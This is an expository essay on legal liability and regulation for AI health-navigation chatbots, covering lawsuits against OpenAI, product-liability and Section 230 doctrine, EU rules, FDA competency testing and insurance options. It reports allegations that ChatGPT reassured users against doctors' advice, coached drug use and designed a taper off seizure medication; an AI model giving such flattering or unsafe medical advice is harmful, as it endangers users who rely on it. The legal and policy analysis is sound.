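Section 4999.9 took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after his embolism, so it is very unlikely to govern what OpenAI did before then. Section 2052 was already in force, but violating it may not be enough to prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not by itself show that he had treated her carelessly. The state's legislature later changed the rule, but OpenAI could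 still argue in California that any injury came from the bad advice, not from the lack of a licence.

Winters's unfair-competition claim could get him a refund of the subscription he bought in June 2025, far less than his medical costs. It also allows a court to order changes, and Winters wants OpenAI to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Such an order would affect far more people than paying him damages would.

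To hold Altman personally liable, Winters must show that Altman took over the company's safety work before GPT-4o's release and handled it carelessly. The privacy claim, which is more novel, is that manipulating a person's medical decisions invades the privacy of the mind.

### Other deaths and injuries

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that GPT-4o acted as an unlicensed medical adviser and "drug coach" and failed to warn him about lethal combinations, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). OpenAI can argue that he chose to take dangerous drugs, but his parents can respond that his choice made an accurate warning more important.

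David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He went into hospital with mental-health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The timing fits his account, but it would also fit if he had turned to ChatGPT because he was already becoming ill.

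Bowen Wan, who had severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the drug that controlled her seizures, Law360 reported. She had been reducing her daily dose from 400 milligrams towards zero. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Unlike Winters, she died after section 4999.9 took effect, but her parents could use it only if the chatbot implied that a licensed human was advising her. Doctors attribute her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also occur in people who take their medicine. No court has tested whether the reduced dose contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

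States have also sued. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general filed coordinated suits on October 14. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that sues over deceptive claims can often win penalties and court orders without proving that the deception injured any particular user. But penalties normally go to the state, so a victory would not necessarily cover an injured user's medical bills.

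### The rulings so far

Courts have mostly decided where and when to hear these cases. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The suits mainly allege psychological harm, including encouragement of delusions and suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Their official title in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) is "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the title is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law, which represents Winters and several others, expected its four suits of October 14 to join the group.

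Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. He doubted that a similar state case would resolve the whole dispute, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame. The same month, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order shows that a court can restrict access to a chatbot before trial. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on December 1 that the San Francisco death suits were still pending.

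The most useful ruling for plaintiffs, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), concerns another company's chatbot, which a mother alleged had contributed to her son's suicide. The federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother pursue a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

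### Is advice a product, a service or speech?

Developers can argue that strict liability covers goods, whereas a chatbot provides a service. Their most helpful precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

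But the same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. Ramesh Jain's original comparison of a health navigator with car navigation would therefore help an injured user.

Trial judges have disagreed on how product liability applies to social-media platforms. In 2023 the state judge overseeing California's cases rejected product-liability claims but let negligence claims proceed, while the federal judge in parallel cases examined the platforms feature by feature. The feature-by-feature approach is why Winters's lawyers write so much about memory and flattery. A court can treat those features as design, but "stay in your recliner" looks like an idea expressed in words. Separating design from content suits claims about addiction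 better than claims about medical advice, where the content of the answer causes the harm. Negligence claims don't depend on that distinction, since people routinely sue doctors over services.

The free-speech defence overlaps with this one. When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reported that legal experts thought the case could depend on it. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported that in August 2026 a federal judge held that algorithms predicting which posts will interest a child are not protected speech. Chatbot replies are closer to ordinary speech than ranking posts is, but doctors' advice is also speech, and patients can sue them when it is careless.

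### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This works well for companies that host other people's material. In September 2026, Google used it to defeat, for now, a suit over fraudulent apps in its store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The defence is weaker when a claim concerns a company's own design. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge sent three cases against social-media companies to trial despite this defence.

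A health navigator is in a weaker position than either, because its own model writes the advice. The developer would have a better argument if the software only displayed a wrong entry from a clinic's file. In the dizzy woman's case, Section 230 might protect the display of her outdated medication list, but probably not the conclusion that her slow pulse was harmless.

Since January 2026, California has also barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or blame someone else.

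### Terms of use and other people's mistakes

In July 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms required private arbitration for most disputes with US users and limited the company's liability to $100 or the past year's payments, whichever was higher. California courts are unlikely to enforce that limit against a serious injury claim. They do not let manufacturers contract out of strict liability to injured consumers and, since the Tunkl case, have refused to enforce some waivers of negligence. The arbitration clause is a bigger obstacle for an injured user because it can keep a case away from a jury. Whether it binds the user may depend on how the user accepted it. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent about whether updated terms bind users, and that the design of the screen matters a great deal.

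Warnings in the product may help OpenAI more than its terms do. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who read it had seen warnings about errors. The journalist also checked the statement and did not believe it, whereas Winters says he followed the advice for weeks.

A user's own carelessness normally reduces compensation in California but does not eliminate it. If a jury valued an injury at $1 million and found the user 30% responsible, the user would receive $700,000. OpenAI has already blamed a user, arguing that the 16-year-old had misused ChatGPT and broken its rules. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Arguing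 that the harm was unforeseeable would be a much weaker defence against Winters, because a person who asks whether to go to hospital may well follow the answer.

A doctor may share the blame too. If a clinic treats the dizzy woman's broken wrist badly after her fall, the developer usually remains liable for the worsened injury, because poor treatment is a foreseeable result of injuring someone. An earlier medical mistake, such as a clinic failing to record her heart drug, is a reason to divide responsibility.

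### Would prompt care have made the difference?

An injured person must normally show that the bad advice more likely than not caused the harm. This is difficult when some patients die even with prompt treatment. The table uses invented numbers for two cases, each with 100 patients who delay care because software told them to wait.

| | Deaths with delay | Deaths with prompt care | Deaths due to delay | Chance that delay caused a given death |
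|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
| Case B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 ÷ 30 = 33% |

A family in case A meets the test, because prompt care would have prevented two of every three deaths. A family in case B does not, so the developer might pay nothing for any of the 10 deaths the same advice caused. By this arithmetic, a family can win only if delay more than doubles the risk.

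The calculation assumes that nobody benefits from delay and that the patient who died was typical of the group. Some courts instead ask only whether the patient would probably have survived with prompt care. Both families would pass that test, because the chances of survival with prompt care were 90% and 80%.

Some states award damages for the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had missed a man's stomach cancer when the man's chance of survival was 37.5%. Massachusetts's highest court allowed his family to recover that share of the damages for his death, but it limited the decision to medical malpractice. A developer could therefore escape the rule by arguing that it is not a doctor. California's courts have rejected the approach even for doctors.

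The woman with the slow pulse has an easier case than most. She fainted at home a few hours after the advice, and hospital staff would probably have been monitoring her by then if she had gone there.

### When device approval blocks a lawsuit

Device regulation can bar some of these claims. Since 1976, federal law has prohibited states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones, and courts treat a damages award as a state requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that his negligence and strict liability claims were barred because the catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review.

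Despite this bar, a patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements and state law independently forbids the same conduct. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court also held that 510(k) clearance generally does not bar state claims, because the FDA mainly compares the device with an older one and does not require a particular safe design.

Devices that enter the market through De Novo, as Natural Cycles did, have partial protection from lawsuits, because one of their special controls may block a claim on the same subject. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), an appeals court held that detailed FDA rules on tampon warnings barred a claim that the maker should have warned users more strongly.

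None of this helps the developers of today's unauthorised navigators, because an FDA decision not to enforce its rules sets no safety requirement that state law could contradict. If a navigator won premarket approval, its users would gain the protection of an outside review but could lose the right to compensation if the reviewed design harmed them. Congress could prevent that loss by preserving state-law claims for consumer health software.

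### Europe's new liability rules

American judges disagree about whether software is a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly makes it one, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update after that date will probably bring software under the new rules.

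An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers how people can be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning, and whether it meets safety rules. A developer that still controls its software through updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale.

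The directive also helps people who cannot see inside the product:

- **Disclosure.** If the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and must protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
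- **Presumed cause.** The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Complex cases.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the person shows that they are likely.

The dizzy woman could ask for the logs that show which medication list the software read. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect. It could also presume that the defect caused her fall, because a fall is a typical result of missing a dangerously slow pulse. The company can rebut each presumption.

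It is still uncertain whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers, because it does not treat information as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health tip did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. A developer might cite this case, but it is a poor comparison because the software generates its advice from the user's own data. The directive's preamble also lists a health-monitoring service that relies on a product's sensors as an example of a digital service that can count as part of the product.

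Developers cannot exclude this liability by contract. They can argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may remove that defence. The defence would be hard to use if a navigator failed to ask about medicines, because doctors have understood the danger of that omission for decades.

### Dividing the loss

Once a court decides that someone must pay, it has to divide the damages. In an example with invented figures, the woman's fall causes $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $200,000 in pain and suffering. A jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to a defective navigator, 20% to the clinic that never recorded her drug, and 20% to the woman, who skipped the review screen.

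| Part of the loss | After her 20% share | Who owes it under California law |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills and wages, $100,000 | $80,000 | She can collect all of it from either the navigator's side or the clinic |
| Pain and suffering, $200,000 | $160,000 | The navigator's side owes $120,000 and the clinic $40,000 |

If the developer and the foundation-model company supplied the same defective product, the injured user could collect the navigator's share of the damages from either. But a company that supplies only a component is normally liable only if the component itself was defective or if the company helped substantially to build it into the finished product. The supplier of a general model that works as described may therefore not be liable, even when the navigator built on it is dangerous. The EU directive also makes component makers liable, and the injured person can claim the full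 amount from any liable company.

The two companies can shift the loss between themselves by contract. A large supplier can often insist on a low cap on its liability, which leaves a small developer to pay for a fault in a model it could not inspect. The injured user is not a party to that contract, so it should not reduce her claim, but she still loses out if the developer runs out of money. Character Technologies, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with lawsuits against it still pending.

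Insurance could cover the gap, but none of the usual policies fits navigators well. Malpractice insurance is designed for licensed professionals. Insurance for technology companies' mistakes often excludes bodily injury, and a general business policy that covers bodily injury may exclude professional advice. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A developer may therefore hold all three policies and still have no cover for a user's injury. European law requires device makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company, but that duty does not apply to the maker of a navigator sold only for wellness.

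A public fund could pay without proof of fault, as the US vaccine-injury programme does with money from a tax on each dose. Liu and Liu make a related proposal for no-fault payments. A levy on subscriptions could finance the fund, which could also recover money from developers whose products led to unusually many claims. The fund would still have to decide which injuries the software caused. The vaccine programme simplifies this with a table of recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear, but nobody has the data to write such a table for health-navigation software.

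## Can physician and device duties be combined?

Many physician and device duties can be combined. A regulator could test health-navigation software before release, as it does a device, and judge the software's advice by a physician's standards. The FDA outlined such an approach in August 2026, and several scholars would go further and license AI as a practitioner. Neither idea is law, and neither would guarantee compensation for an injured user.

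### Two measures of risk

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It contains a grid for rating the risk of each device function.

One axis of the grid measures how far the software directs or takes action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on this axis: giving information without directing action, giving information that directs action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other axis measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

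According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, although both are only information. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

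The table shows where the dizzy woman's navigator falls on the grid, along with some functions it might have. These placements are likely interpretations, not FDA decisions.

| Function | Position on the activity axis | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a chart of her pulse over the past month | Directs nothing | Possibly serious, because she cannot easily check old readings |
| Tells her that her slow pulse is harmless and she should rest | Directs action | Severe |
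| Drafts a lower dose of her heart drug for a doctor to approve | Acts under supervision | Severe, but the doctor may catch the error |
| Changes the dose through her pharmacy | Acts alone | Severe |

The advice to rest is only at the second of the four positions, because the woman decides what to do. Leaving out the instruction would not necessarily move it lower. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an answer can become more directive by being specific and personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. For example, "Your slow pulse is harmless" contains no instruction, but a person who believes it will probably stay at home.

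The FDA is also considering whether software functions are riskier when used by patients than by professionals, since patients are less able to spot a bad answer. It would rate a conversation by where it could realistically lead, because a chat that begins with general facts about dizziness may end by telling the patient what to do. Unnecessary hospital referrals would also count as harm, so a developer could not get a good rating by making its software refer everyone.

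### An examination, then practice

Before release, the maker would have to show that its product is competent. FDA officials based this idea loosely on how physicians train and qualify. A chatbot can't be tested on every question, just as a medical student isn't tested on every patient they might meet.

The first stage, benchmarking, resembles a written examination. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit its product. Three cover safety, four cover clinical skill, two cover reliability across wordings and groups of people, and one covers the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. Several apply directly to the woman's case, testing whether the software resists giving false reassurance, asks follow-up questions and avoids settling on an explanation too early. The tests would also repeat cases in different words. In the Oxford experiment, one chatbot gave opposite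 advice about a brain bleed when the wording changed.

The people who grade the software's answers should be independent of both its maker and the company that developed the foundation model. The FDA would apply the same rule if another language model did the grading.

The second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA lists five methods, in increasing order of rigor:

1. running the software on stored information from real patients;
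2. "shadow deployment", in which the software runs during real care but nobody sees its answers;
3. conversations with trained actors who play patients;
4. review of real cases by clinicians;
5. a study that follows patients forward in time, sometimes with random assignment.

The FDA does not expect every product to need the last method, but a consumer navigator probably needs it if it advises people not to seek urgent care. Stored records don't show what a frightened user would leave out, and neither do tests with actors, who learn their symptoms from a script. Shadow deployment has to run alongside an existing service, such as a telephone nurse line, and many users at home don't have one.

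The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the foundation model. The advice the woman received depended on both the model and an outdated medication list. Even a model that had passed a medical examination could give her bad advice if the developer's software supplied that list.

The FDA has not chosen a pass mark. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible comparisons, a panel of clinicians who agree on the right care and "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. Suppose a panel says that 40 of 200 fictional patients need hospital care today. Individual doctors recognise 30 to 39 of them, with a median of 36. Software that recognises 37 does better than the median doctor but misses three patients the panel would have sent to hospital.

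Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the new vocabulary adds much, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. In Lenz's view, the harder job is writing down what the software must do, which a maker has to finish before anyone can set a pass mark. The FDA's paper does not explain how to write these requirements for software whose answers vary.

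### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this exchange. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of a product, can bankrupt a small company, and cannot predict every failure. The argument has some force for software that changes every few months. But Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, and its author had asked the FDA for this exchange at a 2024 hearing. Lenz notes that the FDA has accepted the principle for other devices but been reluctant to apply it.

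The exchange is riskier for a health navigator than for hospital software, because its developer rarely learns what happened to the user. Sampling conversations would not solve this by itself. If one million conversations include 200 missed emergencies, the illustrative figure used earlier, clinicians who review 1,000 conversations at random should expect to find 0.2 missed emergencies and have only an 18% chance of finding any. If a program first picks out 20,000 conversations that mention dangerous symptoms, and these include all 200 missed emergencies, a random 1,000 of them should contain about ten.

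The reviewers would therefore need to look where the danger is, and to contact some of those users afterwards.

### Files on foundation models

The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" for cases where developers use a supplier's foundation model and cannot inspect it. The supplier would send the file to the agency in confidence. It could describe the model's training data, known medical failures, results for different groups, safeguards and promises to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a developer could refer to the file in an application without seeing its contents.

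The file would not amount to approval of the model for medical use, and the developer would still have to prove that its product was safe. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers may see little reason to take part. A large developer could require a file before buying the model, but a small one usually could not. The proposal would help reviewers understand a navigator, but it would not make the supplier accountable for it.

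### What the paper leaves open

The discussion paper is not policy or even draft guidance. The FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the tests before release fit existing rules, but the monitoring may need new powers.

Most developers of health navigators also first need to know whether their software is a device, and the grid doesn't settle that because it only rates a device's risk. Covington adds that the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to the three device classes or to specific amounts of evidence. The law firm expects formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

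### What the commenters wanted

The comment period ended on October 19. The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely.

The AMA called for oversight based on risk. Vaidya reported that provider groups want to hold developers responsible. For hospital software, this would shift responsibility away from the doctors who use it. Consumer health navigators usually don't involve a doctor, so the harder question is how to divide responsibility between the developer and the foundation-model company.

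The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and foundation-model companies, supports the general idea of the grid. It objects to several details:

- The FDA needs clear criteria, with worked examples, for deciding where a function belongs.
- Sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of the danger.
- Tests should cover defined tasks, such as recognising when someone needs urgent care, because "competency" implies a general ability that the software may not have.
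- The FDA should not assume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it.

The warning about boundaries is persuasive because the FDA's wellness policy already favors vague messages over useful ones, and a badly drawn grid could do the same. The dispute over "competency" is narrower than it looks, since the Chamber's list of tasks overlaps heavily with the FDA's ten elements. But calling a chatbot competent could lead users to assume that it knows its limits.

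The Chamber's last objection offers little defense for consumer navigators. The Chamber would judge risk by how an answer leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the answer first. Nobody reviewed the advice the dizzy woman received, so her navigator would rank as high-risk under the Chamber's own test.

Device companies had made a similar argument before. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in a consultation after a 2024 FDA meeting, the device trade group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. Patients were among those who commented on the 2026 paper, Reuter reported. In a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers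 to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new universal requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. The patients' request is the most relevant to navigators, because injuries cannot be counted unless someone reports them.

### Is a competence test a licence to practise?

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and fear confusion between regulators. U.S. states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Federal device law also bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a lawfully sold device for a patient.

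That restriction protects a human practitioner's judgment, and a consumer navigator involves no practitioner. Measuring whether a product gives safe advice is also a normal part of judging whether it works. The FDA assessed the contraception app Natural Cycles partly by how many users became pregnant, and doing so did not amount to licensing the app to practise gynaecology.

The objection becomes stronger if the FDA decides which clinical tasks software may do without a doctor. A state board could then forbid a task that the FDA had authorised, and federal law would override the state only in some cases. Congress could avoid years of litigation by letting the FDA judge safety and leaving each state to decide whether software may do tasks reserved for licensed professionals.

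### Licensing AI as a practitioner

In March 2026, Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal proposed a system modelled on clinicians' training. It would combine supervised practice, regular assessment and continuous learning. Patel is a Google executive who previously directed the FDA office that wrote the August paper, and Blumenthal is a health-policy scholar at Harvard. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they called existing device rules "ill equipped" to judge generative AI in clinical practice. The FDA cited the proposal in its paper, though Google has an interest in the outcome because it sells a health coach.

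*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) suggests licensing medical AI. It notes that the FDA designed its software rules mainly for narrow tools, while a language model can help with many kinds of diagnosis and treatment. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* explains that the developer would obtain a licence for the base model, with a defined scope of practice and minimum performance within it. Pearson writes in *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* that state medical boards would supervise licensed systems alongside a federal body that harmonised standards.

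A defined scope is the most useful part of this idea. A licence could let a navigator explain blood tests and advise on colds, but require it to refer anyone who takes a heart drug and reports dizziness. Regular reassessment would also suit software that changes after release.

Testing the finished product, as the FDA suggests, is a better choice than licensing the base model. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* observes that one company may build a model, another adapt it and others add plug-ins, with no clear regulatory accountability. A licence for the base model would not show whether the company that adapted it refreshes medication lists. The licence would have to cover the navigator itself, and the supplier would have to share the duty to investigate failures.

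A navigator would also be harder for a board to discipline than a doctor. A suspended doctor's patients can go to a colleague, but suspending a navigator would cut off millions of people on the same day, including some in the middle of following its advice. The board would need smaller penalties, such as withdrawing the navigator's permission to assess slow pulses until the developer corrects the fault.

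In an editorial accompanying the proposal, Rittenberg (2025) called licensing more flexible than the current rules but doubted that it would be enough on its own. The editorial said that some central check before release would probably still be needed, and that it was unclear whether boards could develop the expertise. It also left open who would be liable for errors. Dattani (2025) writes in *From Software to Practitioner* that, under the proposal, liability would move towards developers as their systems became more independent, and that an insurance market could follow.

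That shift might not help patients, because a licensed developer might claim the legal protections that doctors have, such as California's cap on damages for pain and suffering. A legislature that created the licence would have to say whether it included those protections.

### State boards and the federal prescribing bill

Two groups have written bills for states to adopt. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) sorts systems by role, from informational to autonomous, and by medical condition, from preventive to critical. It would create a board of clinicians and technologists, which would need a two-thirds vote to pass any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits market entry. On a board of nine, four members could block a safety restriction that five supported.

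This rule is probably meant to stop doctors from using the board to keep out competitors. That concern is reasonable, since doctors dominate most medical boards. But the rule also makes it harder for the board to respond to a newly discovered danger, when it most needs to act quickly. Letting the board impose emergency restrictions by simple majority, with a fixed end date, would address both problems.

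ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* has an advisory board instead. ALEC is a conservative organisation that drafts model laws for state legislators. The act's definition excludes software that only stores, displays or retrieves information without interpreting it for a particular patient. That exclusion would apply to the screen showing the woman's medication list, but not to the advice about her pulse.

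The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval. The software would need authorisation from both the state and the FDA, which makes the bill the clearest attempt to combine a practitioner's permission with a device's. It was still in committee when Penn LDI described it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Utah's renewal pilot went ahead without it. The bill would not change the rules for a navigator that only gives advice.

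### Duties tiered by function

A legislature could attach duties to what the software does without requiring a licence. The table gives an example that draws on both physician and device duties.

| What the navigator does | Duties taken from physicians | Duties taken from device makers |
|---|---|---|
| Displays records and readings | Confidentiality | Accurate transfer and correction of data |
| Coaches sleep, diet or exercise | Disclosure of commercial interests | Basic testing and a way to complain |
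| Interprets symptoms and advises when to seek care | Asking for missing facts, explaining the risk of waiting, referral and follow-up | Evidence from real users, hazard analysis, incident reports and control of updates |
| Changes treatment | All of these, plus permission to prescribe | The strongest evidence, with continuous monitoring |

This arrangement fits Nag and Jain's comparison more closely than applying one model to the whole product. The woman's navigator would have had to ask about her medicines and message her an hour later, and its developer would have had to test both features.

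The main difficulty is that users move between tiers without noticing. A woman asking when to go to bed may mention that she nearly fainted. The developer should therefore meet the duties of the highest tier that the software reaches in realistic conversations, or reliably prevent it from reaching that tier.

One authorised product suggests how such a barrier could work. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc's software, in which a language model conducts the conversation but a fixed protocol determines the decisions under a clinician's supervision. This is hard to reconcile with the health department's statement in September 2026 that no authorised device used generative AI, unless the department does not count a model that only handles the conversation. A navigator could work the same way, with a fixed rule that anyone who reports dizziness and a slow pulse is asked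 about medicines and, if the answer is unclear, referred.

### Insurance, a no-fault fund and a safe harbour

Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that there was money to pay the hospital bills of people harmed by the software, which tests and licences do not. Most places already require drivers to carry it. An insurer might also refuse to cover a developer that had not tested its product.

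The pressure on developers to prevent injuries depends on how many injuries lead to successful claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious injury costs $300,000, and that one navigator injures one user per million each year while another injures five. If every injured user were compensated, insurance would have to cover 30 cents per user each year for the safer product and $1.50 for the other. If only one in ten could prove a claim, the costs would fall to 3 cents and 15 cents, which would give the second developer little reason to improve.

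A **no-fault fund** would pay injured people without requiring proof of carelessness or a defect. New Zealand's public scheme covers injuries from accidents, whoever caused them, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. It would pay for the dizzy woman's fall whether or not software contributed. But it mostly excludes illness, unless the illness was caused by work or by treatment from registered health professionals. Someone whose asthma attack became worse because a chatbot advised waiting would probably receive nothing. A fund for health navigators would have to cover harm from delayed treatment too.

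A flat levy would make careful companies pay for careless ones, so each developer's levy should rise with the claims against that developer. The fund could also share its claims data with regulators.

A **safe harbour** would protect a developer from some lawsuits if its software had passed approved tests. Supporters can argue that predictable rules encourage companies to test and to offer useful advice instead of telling everyone to see a doctor. Utah's law on mental-health chatbots already contains a limited version. A supplier that files and follows a written safety policy gains a defence against claims of unlicensed practice.

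Complete protection is harder to defend. In 1995 Michigan barred most lawsuits over drugs that the FDA had approved, and it repealed the law in 2023. Under a similar rule for navigators, the woman would bear the whole loss from a failure that the tests had missed. Under a narrower rule, courts could presume that a developer took reasonable care unless the user showed that the developer knew of the fault. The protection should apply only to the version that passed the tests, and only while the developer monitors it and reports injuries.

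### The options compared

| Option | Who is answerable | Check before release | Who detects harm | Who pays | People with little access to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's competency approach | Maker of the finished device | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation | Maker, perhaps with outside clinicians | Left to liability law | Benefit if the FDA allows use without a clinician |
| AI licence | Licence holder | Examination and supervised practice | Boards, through complaints and reassessment | Unsettled | Benefit only if the licence allows independent practice |
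| Tiered duties | Developer | More evidence for riskier functions | Developer, through follow-up and reports | Left to liability law | Keep simple functions; may wait longer for risky ones |
| Compulsory insurance | Whoever is legally liable | Whatever the insurer demands | Insurer, through claims | Insurer | May face higher prices or fewer products |
| No-fault fund | Fund for payment; a regulator for safety | None by itself | Fund, through claims | Developers, through a levy | Can claim more easily without a lawyer |
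| Safe harbour | Developer, with less liability | The tests that earn protection | Developer, if monitoring is a condition | Often the injured user | May get more products but less compensation |

These options are compatible, because some govern the quality of the advice and others govern compensation. A safe harbour with a no-fault fund would be fairer than a safe harbour alone, since the woman would give up a lawsuit but still receive payment. Tiered duties would give the fund better evidence, because a developer that has to follow up its riskiest advice will learn about more injuries.

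People with little access to a doctor stand to gain or lose the most from a navigator, depending on its quality. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that it can work where clinicians are scarce. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel also connect licensing with shortages of health workers. A rule that a doctor must approve every answer would protect people who already have a doctor, but it would keep many others from using the software.

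The FDA's proposed comparison with a median clinician can mislead when people cannot easily see a clinician. For someone three hours from the nearest clinic, the realistic alternative may be a web search or waiting until Monday. Software that is slightly worse than a doctor could still help that person, but only if it works better than what they would otherwise have done. The chatbots in the Oxford experiment did not meet that condition. A regulator could require developers to include people without a regular doctor in their trials and to measure whether those people could follow advice to go to hospital.
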